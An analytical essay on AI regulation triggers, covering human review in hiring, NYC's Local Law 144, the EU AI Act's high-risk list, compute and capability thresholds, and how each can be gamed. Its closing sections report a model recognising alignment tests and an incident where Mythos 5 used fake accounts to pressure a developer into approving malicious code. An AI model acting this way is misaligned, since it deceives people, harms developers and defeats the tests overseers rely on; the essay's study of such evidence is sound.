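### Whether reviewers really decide

Studies have found that human reviewers sometimes defer to AI recommendations and sometimes judge independently. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with neutral AI, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time.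 Some followed biased recommendations that they considered poor or unimportant.

This is strong evidence that a human reviewer won't necessarily remove the software's bias. It doesn't show that people would follow an obviously bad recommendation as readily. The main candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree. The participants also weren't choosing their own future colleagues.

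Experienced staff did better at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, its investigation rates for reports about Black and white children would have differed by 20 percentage points. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In an earlier study of the hotline, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow a score when the system had displayed the wrong one, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

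The hotline staff had an advantage over Anna because they knew what the caller had said and could compare it with the score. An employer that gives recruiters only a ranked list, and one morning to review 400 applications, shouldn't expect the same results.

A reviewer's independence from the system doesn't always improve decisions. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. Employees hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers who more often overruled its recommendations hired workers who left sooner, which suggests that many of their exceptions were mistakes or favouritism.

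### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has tried making safeguards depend on how much weight an employer gives software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

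The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. US employment regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it might face a claim under other laws.

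The audit can also miss discrimination in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job, but merging the data gives 75 of 200 for both sexes and a ratio of 1.

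### How employers can decide the law doesn't apply

The law covers software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, later adopted a rule that limits this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the software's score, ranking or other simplified output
- the employer gives that output more weight than any other single criterion
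- the employer uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way, including by a person.

In the second situation, the rule can cover software that has much less influence on a decision than software it leaves out. If a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the rule doesn't cover the software, because the interview carries more weight. If the score counts for 12% and eight other criteria count for 11% each, the rule does cover it.

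An employer can also set these weights itself, or decide afterwards how to describe them. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties because they organise their hiring differently. An applicant can't see the weights and has no formal legal way to challenge the employer's conclusion that it is out of scope.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, looking through its website and its profiles on job sites as an applicant might. The study found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

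The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices by email or hidden the audit where the students didn't find it. The study calls this "null compliance": an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. The sample also came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University students, so it is weaker evidence about warehouses and restaurants.

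The researchers wrote to the employers and received 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law didn't apply. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers that had given up the tools, even without enforcement. The law therefore changed some employers' behaviour, but a company that drops a tool to avoid an audit may replace it with human judgment that is less fair.

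Publishing a bad audit result can expose an employer to a discrimination lawsuit. The employer may find it cheaper to conclude that its recruiters make the decisions and risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it.

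A later search found more audits, but still very few for large employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public report they could find by early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten.

### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the review called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its information line about hiring tools never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain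 to the employer. The department had received only two complaints, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

Better phone lines would solve only part of this problem. To make a useful complaint, a rejected applicant has to know that the employer used a tool and suspect that it carried more weight than any other factor. Hardly any applicant can know how much weight the tool carried.

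The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and data quality. This is good evidence that the department checked badly. It is little evidence of how many employers wrongly exclude themselves, because these 32 had already acted as if the law applied to them.

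Six months before the report, the department's commissioner told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). In its response to the Comptroller, the department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why there were so few complaints, according to Timko and Schmidt.

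That may change under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its priorities. The firm advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. With more staff, the department could ask employers for their weights and check them against real decisions, but the definition it applies would still exclude a score worth 40% of a decision.

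### The case for counting human review

Supporters of counting human review argue that people can catch mistakes that software can't, as the hotline staff did, and that the law should reward companies for paying them to do it. If Ben spends three minutes on each of 400 applications, one vacancy takes him 20 hours, which costs his employer €800 at €40 an hour. If the employer has the same legal duties with Anna, who spends one minute on each, the law gives it no reason to pay for Ben.

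This is a good argument for rewarding careful review, but exempting the whole decision is a risky way to do it. An employer could avoid paying for either the safeguards or Ben by hiring Anna and giving her a more impressive job description. Ben also can't replace every safeguard. A bias audit across thousands of applications could detect that the software ranks women over 50 slightly too low at every employer that uses it, but Ben may not notice because he sees only the applicants for his own vacancies.

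Giving companies a smaller legal benefit for involving a human would avoid much of this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine describes three levels of human involvement in the rules under the Colorado Privacy Act, which is separate from the state's new AI statute. People can opt out of profiling for important decisions if the processing is solely automated or a human merely reviews it. If a human is more fully involved, the company can refuse the opt-out but must still give the person certain information about the decision. Under a similar rule, Ben's employer would get some benefit from his work, and applicants would still learn about the software.

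Colorado's AI statute treats human review as a safeguard after a refusal. The reviewer must have training, authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the output and its limits. They must also consider the available primary evidence and can't simply defer to the software. Anna wouldn't meet these requirements even if her employer called her the final decision-maker.

### What to measure

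Anna and Ben have the same override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that a reviewer changes, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A low rate can mean that the reviewer isn't thinking or that the software is good, and a high rate can mean that reviewers are correcting errors carefully or that managers are overriding the test to hire their friends.

A better measurement would compare what recruiters do with and without the ranking. For a random sample of vacancies, an employer could hide the ranking until the recruiter had chosen 20 people. Suppose Anna's choices usually match 11 of the software's top 20 when she can't see the ranking and all 20 when she can. The ranking changes about nine places on each of her shortlists. If Ben's choices usually match 19 without the ranking and all 20 with it, the ranking changes about one place on each of his. Both recruiters leave 98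 of every 100 shortlists unchanged when they can see the ranking, but the software has far more influence over Anna.

Employers could also plant errors by adding fictitious applications to a test vacancy and ranking a well-qualified one near the bottom. If recruiters correct the error nine times in ten, their review has some value, but if they correct it only once in ten, the law should treat the ranking as the decision. To learn whether real overrides improve on the ranking, an employer would also need to follow the people it hired, as Hoffman, Kahn and Li did.

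These tests would cost money, so demanding them from a shop that hires two people a year would be unreasonable. A software company with hundreds of customers could run them for a sample of employers and publish the results. An employer that wanted lighter duties because it uses human reviewers could be required to produce its own results.

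## What each trigger catches and what it misses

Every trigger leaves some cases in doubt, so each has to place the burden of proof on someone. If employers have to prove that their recruiters' reviews are real, they lose when the evidence is unclear. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act burdens companies too heavily by overregulating high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly bought time. An effect test can place the burden on the affected person instead, as it did on the Uber drivers who had to show how much they were losing to software they couldn't examine. Who should carry the burden depends on which mistakes are worse, and the four approaches make different ones.

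### Four cases

The following four cases are invented. An employer uses software to rank job applicants. An online company charges more to customers who seem unlikely to shop around and shows gambling advertisements to people who have trouble stopping. A university laboratory trains a small model to design proteins. A law firm uses one of the world's most capable models, but only to correct the grammar in finished letters.

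| Case | Effect test | Use list | Compute threshold | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Catches it, unless a recruiter really decides | Catches it, because recruitment is on the list | Misses it, because ranking CVs takes little compute | Misses it, because ranking CVs is not a dangerous ability |
| Personalised prices and gambling advertisements | Catches the worst cases, such as exploiting a known weakness | Mostly misses them: the AI Act lists only life and health insurance prices, and Colorado excludes advertising | Misses them, because a simple model is enough | Misses them, unless a model is extremely good at manipulation |
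| Small protein model | Misses it, because it makes no decision about a person | Misses it, because no entry covers it | Misses it, because training took too little compute | Catches it, if someone has to test it |
| Frontier model that corrects grammar | Misses it, because nobody's situation changes | Misses it, because the use is harmless | Catches the model, whatever the use | Catches the model, if it has dangerous abilities |

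Careful human review can take the ranking tool outside the effect test, but the tool stays on the AI Act's list. Only the effect test covers the prices and advertisements. The AI Act bans AI that exploits vulnerable people and causes them significant harm, but this ban doesn't provide notice or an explanation in milder cases. It can also be unclear whether a list covers a system that resembles one of its entries. In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act*, Hauer, Krafft and colleagues (2023) applied the 2021 draft to a screen that chose advertisements by analysing passers-by. They couldn't classify it because the heading in the draft mentioned categorising people, but the entry below it covered only identifying them.

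Suppose the protein model has 500 million parameters and was trained on 200 billion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (5 × 10^8) × (2 × 10^11), or 6 × 10^20 FLOP. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 is more than 16,000 times as high. Even the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, 10^23, was more than 160 times as high. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, so a threshold that suits chatbots may be useless for protein models.

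A capability test could show whether the protein model would help someone make a virus more dangerous, but perhaps no one is required to run one. The companies' frameworks apply to their own models, and the European code of practice is for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so neither covers a university that posts its protein model online.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that high-risk status depends on the area in which people use a system, not on its architecture, so the law firm has no high-risk duties. The model's developer still has duties, and should, because another customer could use the same model to attack a hospital's computers. Requiring the developer to test the model is therefore not over-inclusive, though requiring the law firm to explain every corrected comma would be. Only the compute threshold can cover this model before training starts.

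### How many systems the AI Act's list covers

In 2021 the European Commission estimated that no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Lawmakers had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so the Commission reasoned that a category meant for exceptional circumstances should be small, rather than counting applications.

Four later studies reported higher figures. Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) surveyed start-ups. Hauer and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and a lawyer, classified projects from a public German database. appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) looked at systems for company departments such as marketing and human resources. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) is the only one of the four to apply the final Act.

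| What the study covered | Rules | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems of 113 European start-ups | Draft | 33–50% | Not separately reported |
| 514 German projects | 2021 draft | 31% | 21 more projects, left out |
| 106 systems for company departments | Drafts of 2021 and 2022 | 18% | 40% |
| 559 German start-ups | Final Act, without the filter | 25% | 69 more start-ups, left out |

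These percentages are hard to compare because they count different things. The 2026 study classified each start-up by its riskiest product, and the start-ups averaged nearly four products each. If every product had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, about a quarter of start-ups would have at least one high-risk product. A result of 25% of start-ups is therefore compatible with 7% of products, which is well inside the Commission's range, although the study concludes that the range doesn't apply to German start-ups. The true share of products is probably higher than 7%, because one company's products tend to resemble each other.

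In the study by Hauer and colleagues, 135 of the 160 high-risk projects came under the product route, and 98 of those were medical devices. Only 25 projects, or 5% of all projects in the database, matched a use in Annex III. The database also included only projects that someone had chosen to describe publicly. The 31% share of high-risk projects therefore reflects the number of medical projects in the database more than the breadth of the Annex III list.

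appliedAI's 2023 study is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested proposals that changed before they became law. Its large unclear group is still informative. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and none of the 14 marketing systems were, but seven of the ten accounting and finance systems were unclear. If every unclear system had turned out to be high-risk, the overall share would have been 58%, not 18%. The doubts concerned questions such as when software that recommends a task is allocating work, and whether a company that looks for money laundering is acting for the police. The Commission's draft guidelines have since addressed the second question with the example of an accounting firm.

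appliedAI expected companies in doubt to treat a system as high-risk, and had heard from vendors that customers were already avoiding AI that might qualify. In New York City, nearly all the employers who replied to researchers said the hiring law didn't apply to them. An unclear trigger can thus scare one company away from a harmless product while another company uses a harmful one without safeguards.

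### How consistently people classify the same system

Hauer and colleagues had three reviewers independently classify 514 projects. All three agreed on 60.5% of them, compared with the 26% expected if they had chosen at random in the same proportions. Agreement didn't noticeably improve with practice, but discussion settled all but 21 of the disputed projects. The computer scientists had struggled with references to other laws, and the lawyer with unfamiliar technology. This suggests that a mixed team could remove much of the inconsistency, but a start-up with six employees may not have one.

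Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of one very large company an online questionnaire for classifying their own AI systems under the final Act. Of the 67 who used it alone, 21 reported difficulties, and nine of these mentioned the question about EU product laws. In a smaller group that researchers watched, half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the questionnaire without help. The study didn't measure whether the classifications were correct, and because each person classified a different system, it can't show how often two people would disagree about the same one.

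*AIReg-Bench* (2025) measured how closely legal experts agreed when judging whether documents complied with the AI Act. Three experts judged each document, and their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The paper considers this too low for strong conclusions. Deciding whether a system complies is a different task from deciding whether the law covers it, and may be harder.

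The 2026 study of start-ups also tested classification by a vote of five language models, which human reviewers then checked. The models agreed with the reviewers 89.6% of the time. They marked 49 low-risk start-ups as high-risk and missed no high-risk ones, so relying on them alone would have raised the share classified as high-risk from 25% to 35%.

The absence of misses is less reassuring because the reviewers saw the models' answer before giving their own. People often follow a recommendation, as they did in the CV-screening experiment in Washington. In a separate test using scenarios with known answers, *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), the software found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, but 18% of those it marked as high-risk were not. Models have improved a great deal since the five that voted, but better reasoning can't supply facts that a company's website leaves out. Missing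 details were a main reason the human reviewers couldn't classify 69 start-ups.

### Harms that only add up

Some harms are too small to notice in any one decision. Suppose an online shop's software charges five million customers 40 cents more per order because they rarely compare prices, and each places 30 orders a year. Each customer loses €12 a year, and together they lose €60 million. Or suppose a video service changes its recommendations so that 20 million viewers each watch six more minutes a day. That is about 37 hours a year for each viewer and 730 million hours for all of them.

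An effect test could add up one person's losses over time without being reworded. The Amsterdam court of appeal's rulings on Uber and Ola already suggest this approach. It might help the viewers, some of whom would regret losing 37 hours, but it wouldn't help the shop's customers, because €12 a year is still trivial. A law would have to add up losses across people to cover them, and the test in Article 22 is the effect on one person.

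Supporters of extending the test can argue that €60 million is a large amount of money even if each customer loses little. Small losses are also the least likely to be corrected, since nobody sues over €12 and only the shop can see the pattern. If the customers who rarely compare prices are mostly old or ill, the software may also be taking money from the people who can least spare it.

One objection is that losses to different people don't simply add up. If 5,000 people lose €12,000 each, the total is also €60 million, but some of them may lose their homes. Another is that almost any change to a popular website would count as significant. If the shop also charged other customers 40 cents less, the law would have to specify whether their gains cancel the losses.

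The strongest objection is that Article 22's safeguards would give five million customers the right to have a person review a decision about 40 cents. Very few would use that right, and the shop would spend more on each review than the customer could get back.

This is a good reason not to stretch Article 22 to cover such harms, but they still need attention. A trigger based on how many people a system reaches, with a safeguard that examines the whole population, would fit better. Bommasani and colleagues cite the EU's Digital Services Act as an example, which puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. They add that impact depends on the type of use as well as the amount. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the leading AI companies to look at "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI.

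The shop could keep a random 1% of customers on standard prices and report the difference to a regulator. That would cost little and reveal the pattern without relying on customer complaints. But a reach trigger would also miss some harmful systems, because a gambling site with 50,000 users could do serious harm while staying far below the threshold.

### Combining triggers

**A list with a filter.** The AI Act's filter removes some systems that the list shouldn't cover, such as the bank's document sorter, but it can't add systems that the list misses. Legislators built the list on abstract views about types of use, while *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that providers applying the filter have to assess the concrete probability of significant harm.

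Even fairly accurate providers could wrongly exempt many systems. Suppose 1,000 systems match the list, 300 of them deserve an exemption, and providers judge correctly 90% of the time. They exempt 270 systems correctly and 70 wrongly, so about a fifth of the exempted systems should have kept their safeguards. Providers also have a financial reason to err towards exempting a system rather than keeping its safeguards.

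The European Commission had proposed that providers stop registering exempted systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*, the EU's data protection bodies opposed this because they thought it would undermine accountability and public trust. Lawmakers kept a shorter form of registration, so it should at least be possible to count the exemptions. Nobody yet knows how many there will be, and the 2026 study of start-ups left the filter out for lack of guidance.

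**Compute, then capability tests.** Testing only the models above a compute threshold saves money, but it misses dangerous models below the threshold as well as those the tests fail to detect. If 80% of dangerous models are above the threshold and the tests detect 90% of those, the combination catches 72%, fewer than either step would alone. The protein model would not be tested because it is below the threshold.

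A second trigger would reduce this problem. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that may pose systemic risk even if they meet no numerical threshold. But the panel has to know about a model first, and the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so an alert wouldn't extend them to a model that can only design proteins. Lawmakers could add a separate trigger for models trained on biological data, but a threshold low enough to cover that model would probably also cover many harmless research projects. That would be acceptable if the first requirement were a short test rather than a licence.

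**Graded duties.** Canada's four levels and Colorado's staged notices both avoid relying on a single threshold. Brundage and colleagues propose similar grading for audits, with a basic level for all frontier developers and a more thorough one for the companies closest to the state of the art. Mistakes in classification then do less harm, because a system placed one level too low still has some safeguards.

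More levels also mean more boundaries to argue about. Suppose a single threshold misclassifies 10 of every 100 systems, at an average cost of €100,000 each, or €1 million in total. Four levels might misclassify 25, but at only €30,000 each, or €750,000. Spending an extra €2,500 per system on lawyers to work out its level would cancel the €250,000 saving. Grading therefore seems most useful where the levels are easy to tell apart, as with Colorado's distinction between people who got the loan and people who didn't.

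### What would show which errors cost more

Estimates of the cost of over-inclusion differ widely, even though this should be the easier side to measure. In 2021 the European Commission put the extra cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system. A study supporting the Commission's assessment, which the appliedAI Institute cites, estimated that setting up and maintaining compliance as a whole would cost a company with 50 employees and one product €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

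The difference in cost per system is large enough to determine whether a broader trigger is worthwhile. Suppose it burdens eight more harmless systems for every extra harmful one it catches. At €7,000 per system, the broader trigger is worthwhile if a missed harmful system does more than €56,000 of damage; at €319,000, the threshold is about €2.6 million. After the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027, regulators could measure the cost by asking a sample of companies what they spent and subtracting what they would have spent anyway.

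The harm from under-inclusion is harder to measure because nobody monitors the systems that a trigger misses. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, and describe such reports as a first step towards weighing the costs and benefits of regulation. But they warn that people underreport even when the law requires reports. Incident reports would work reasonably well for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice but badly for the ranking tool, since a rejected applicant rarely knows that the software made a mistake.

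A random audit of systems the trigger doesn't cover would fill part of this gap. Suppose a regulator examines 200 of 20,000 exempt or unlisted systems and finds that ten do serious harm. The best estimate is that 1,000 of the 20,000 do, with a plausible range of roughly 500 to 1,800. If the auditors also estimated how much harm each of the ten had done, lawmakers could compare that harm with companies' compliance costs. Asking several independent teams to classify the same 200 systems under the final guidelines would show how much of the problem comes from unclear wording.

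No audit of this kind can settle the question for the protein model. If such models have never helped anyone cause an epidemic, that may be because the risk is small or because nobody has tried. Waiting for better data could lead to a great many deaths. Laboratory studies can show how much a model helps with particular steps, but lawmakers will still have to judge how likely an attack is and how much inconvenience to harmless research they will accept to prevent one.

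## How each trigger can be gamed

A trigger can miss a harmful system by accident, or because a company has taken steps to stay outside it. French labour law shows that many companies will do this when crossing a legal threshold costs them money. For years, a French company with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing scheme, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found far fewer firms with 50 employees than with 49, a drop that doesn't appear in the United States. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had exactly 49 again the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The paper estimated that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

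Many of these firms seem to have kept hiring while reporting 49 employees, and so avoided having a works council. The peak at 49 appeared in tax records, which contained only the number of employees that each firm reported. When Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated firm sizes from social security records, in which employers list every worker, the peak disappeared. The share of firms that reported too few employees rose from about 50% to 70% as their recalculated size approached 50. The share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% at a reported size of 50, but didn't jump at a recalculated size of 50.

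The two studies don't fully agree. Garicano and colleagues also found a break at 50 employees in social security data, though a less clear one, so some firms may really have stayed small rather than underreported their size. Similarly, an AI developer could stay below a compute threshold by training a smaller model, which may reduce the risk, or by training the same model and underreporting the compute, which leaves the risk unchanged.

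False reporting was easy in France because the legal headcount was complicated, workers couldn't get the contract details they needed to check it, and a wrong number on the tax form carried no substantial penalty. Rejected job applicants are in much the same position as those workers because they can't see how much weight an employer gave to its software.

### Splitting a decision or calling it advice

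A lender can try to avoid an effect test by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with the simplest version of this by treating a score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But a lender could still buy scores from five agencies and have its software refuse anyone whose total is below 300. Each agency could then argue that its own score doesn't determine the result. The applicant can contest the refusal because the lender's software is still making an automated decision. But the lender can explain only how it added up the scores, which leaves much the same gap the CJEU was trying to close.

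Nobody has shown that companies split decisions in order to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA was selling information to lenders decades before the GDPR existed.

A company can also call the software's output advice and have an employee approve it. The label counts for little, because judges look at what the employee does. There is better evidence that companies do this, since the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber's human review was merely symbolic, though this doesn't prove that Uber designed the review to avoid the law. In New York City, employers can decide for themselves that a hiring tool doesn't carry enough weight to be covered by the law, and it is similarly unclear how many of those claiming to be exempt are wrong.

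A third possibility is to split one decision into several smaller ones. A platform that used to suspend drivers for two weeks could suspend them for one day and renew the suspension every morning. No single suspension looks serious, but the driver loses the same income. A court could prevent this by adding up the effects on one driver over time, as the Amsterdam rulings suggest it should.

### Describing a product narrowly

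Whether a product falls under the AI Act's list of uses depends on what its provider says it is for, so the simplest way to avoid the list is to describe the product more narrowly. A company whose software ranks job applicants could sell it as a tool for "organising recruitment documents". In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to describe what the software can do and leave no ambiguity about its intended use. Any disclaimer has to be clear, specific and consistent across all the provider's materials, including sales videos.

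A provider could also divide a product into parts that look harmless. Suppose one module copies qualifications from CVs into a table, a second compares them with the job advertisement, and a third ranks the applicants. The first module might qualify for the filter on its own, as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission treats the modules as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person, and then none of them can use the filter. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work together. A module that is genuinely separable and doesn't feed into the decision, such as a room-booking calendar sold with the ranking tool, can stay exempt.

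This rule is harder to apply if three companies sell the modules and an employer connects them. Each company could truthfully describe its own module as harmless. The employer would probably become the provider of the combined system and take on a provider's duties, although it may know the least about how the modules work.

**What an exempt provider has to do.** A provider that relies on the filter must write an assessment before it puts the system on the market or into service. According to the European Commission, the assessment should cover four points:

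- what the provider intends the system to do
- why the system matches an entry on the high-risk list
- which filter condition applies, and why
- why the system doesn't profile people.

The provider must also register the system, and the Commission encourages customers to check the register before they buy.

National authorities can re-examine the classification and order the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those requirements. This motive may be hard to prove, because a provider with a plausible assessment on file can say it made an honest mistake. It would then have to correct the product but might avoid a fine.

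A more serious gap is that these duties apply only to providers that accept their product is on the list and then claim an exemption. A provider that calls its ranking tool a document organiser, and concludes that it was never on the list, doesn't register anything. A dishonest company would therefore do better to misdescribe its product than to claim an exemption falsely. An authority can still catch the false description by comparing it with the product's advertising, but it has to find the product first.

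All of this gaming is still only feared, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet.

### Keeping the compute count low

A developer can reduce the compute it has to count by training a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model may learn much of what the larger one can do. For example, generating one trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, including the generated text, takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the AI Act's threshold, unless the regulator also counts the compute used to train the larger model.

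Small models are cheaper to run, so developers have a good commercial reason to use distillation, and its popularity isn't evidence of gaming. But a regulator that relies on the threshold could miss a dangerous model whatever the developer's motive.

A developer can split a training run between two cloud companies, using 6 × 10^24 FLOP at each. Neither company sees a run above the 10^25 threshold, although the total is 1.2 × 10^25. The developer must still add the two amounts together, so it can stay below the threshold only by reporting a false figure.

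Regulators currently have little chance of catching this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examines policies in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and finds that all of them rely on self-reported figures. None includes an independent technical way to verify those figures. Ansari assesses 20 tools that might help, including these five:

| Tool | Readiness | Main limitation |
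|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Ready now | Each company sees only its own computers |
| Software that recognises AI training from patterns of computer use | Ready now if customers cooperate | 95% accurate in one set of tests, but unproven against customers who try to hide |
| Electricity monitoring | Ready now for rough estimates | Can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation by itself |
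| Identity checks on large customers | Close to ready | Cloud companies would have to share information |
| Counters built into chips | Needs research | 18 months to four years to develop, then about four years to spread |

Billing records are the most promising of these in the short term. A cloud company wants payment for every hour a customer uses its chips, so it has a strong reason to keep accurate records. The records are much less useful when a developer owns its data centres, because no outside supplier bills it.

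In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, ask the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. No developer is publicly known to have under-reported its compute to avoid a threshold, but this is weak evidence that none has, because hardly anyone is checking.

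### Weak tests

A developer can keep a model below a capability threshold by not looking very hard for the dangerous ability. If a model completes a difficult step one time in ten, 20 attempts will probably reveal the ability, but three attempts have only a 27% chance of doing so (1 − 0.9^3). A developer that stops at three spends less on testing, is less likely to have to pay for safeguards, and can usually report truthfully that the model failed every time.

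The companies also set their own thresholds and can change them as their models improve, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised their frameworks. Still, the thresholds do seem to constrain them at least sometimes. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that it had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI placed its Astra model at its highest level. No published evidence shows that either company tested a model badly on purpose.

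Outside testing doesn't fully solve the problem if the developer controls it. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers can strongly influence when an outside assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the public sees it. The contracts are rarely public, so readers usually can't tell how long a team that found nothing had to test the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when everyone is honest, because the model may suspect it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

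A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from an alignment test, which is supposed to show how the model behaves in ordinary work. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good result may apply only to tests. Researchers would normally compare the cases in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't. But if it suspected a test in 96% of cases, only about 40 in every 1,000 would be left to compare with the rest, and those might be unusual in other ways.

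The 96% figure doesn't show that the suspicion changed what the model did. Anthropic has studied this more directly by examining the model's internal activity. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to the post, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. This omission matters because a model that becomes slightly more polite in a test is much less worrying than one that stops sabotaging its work.

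A similar question arose after an AISI test in July 2026, in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether they did so because of better training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

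Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good reason, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a failed test because the model noticed it was being tested, though it has reason to be cautious about a passed one.

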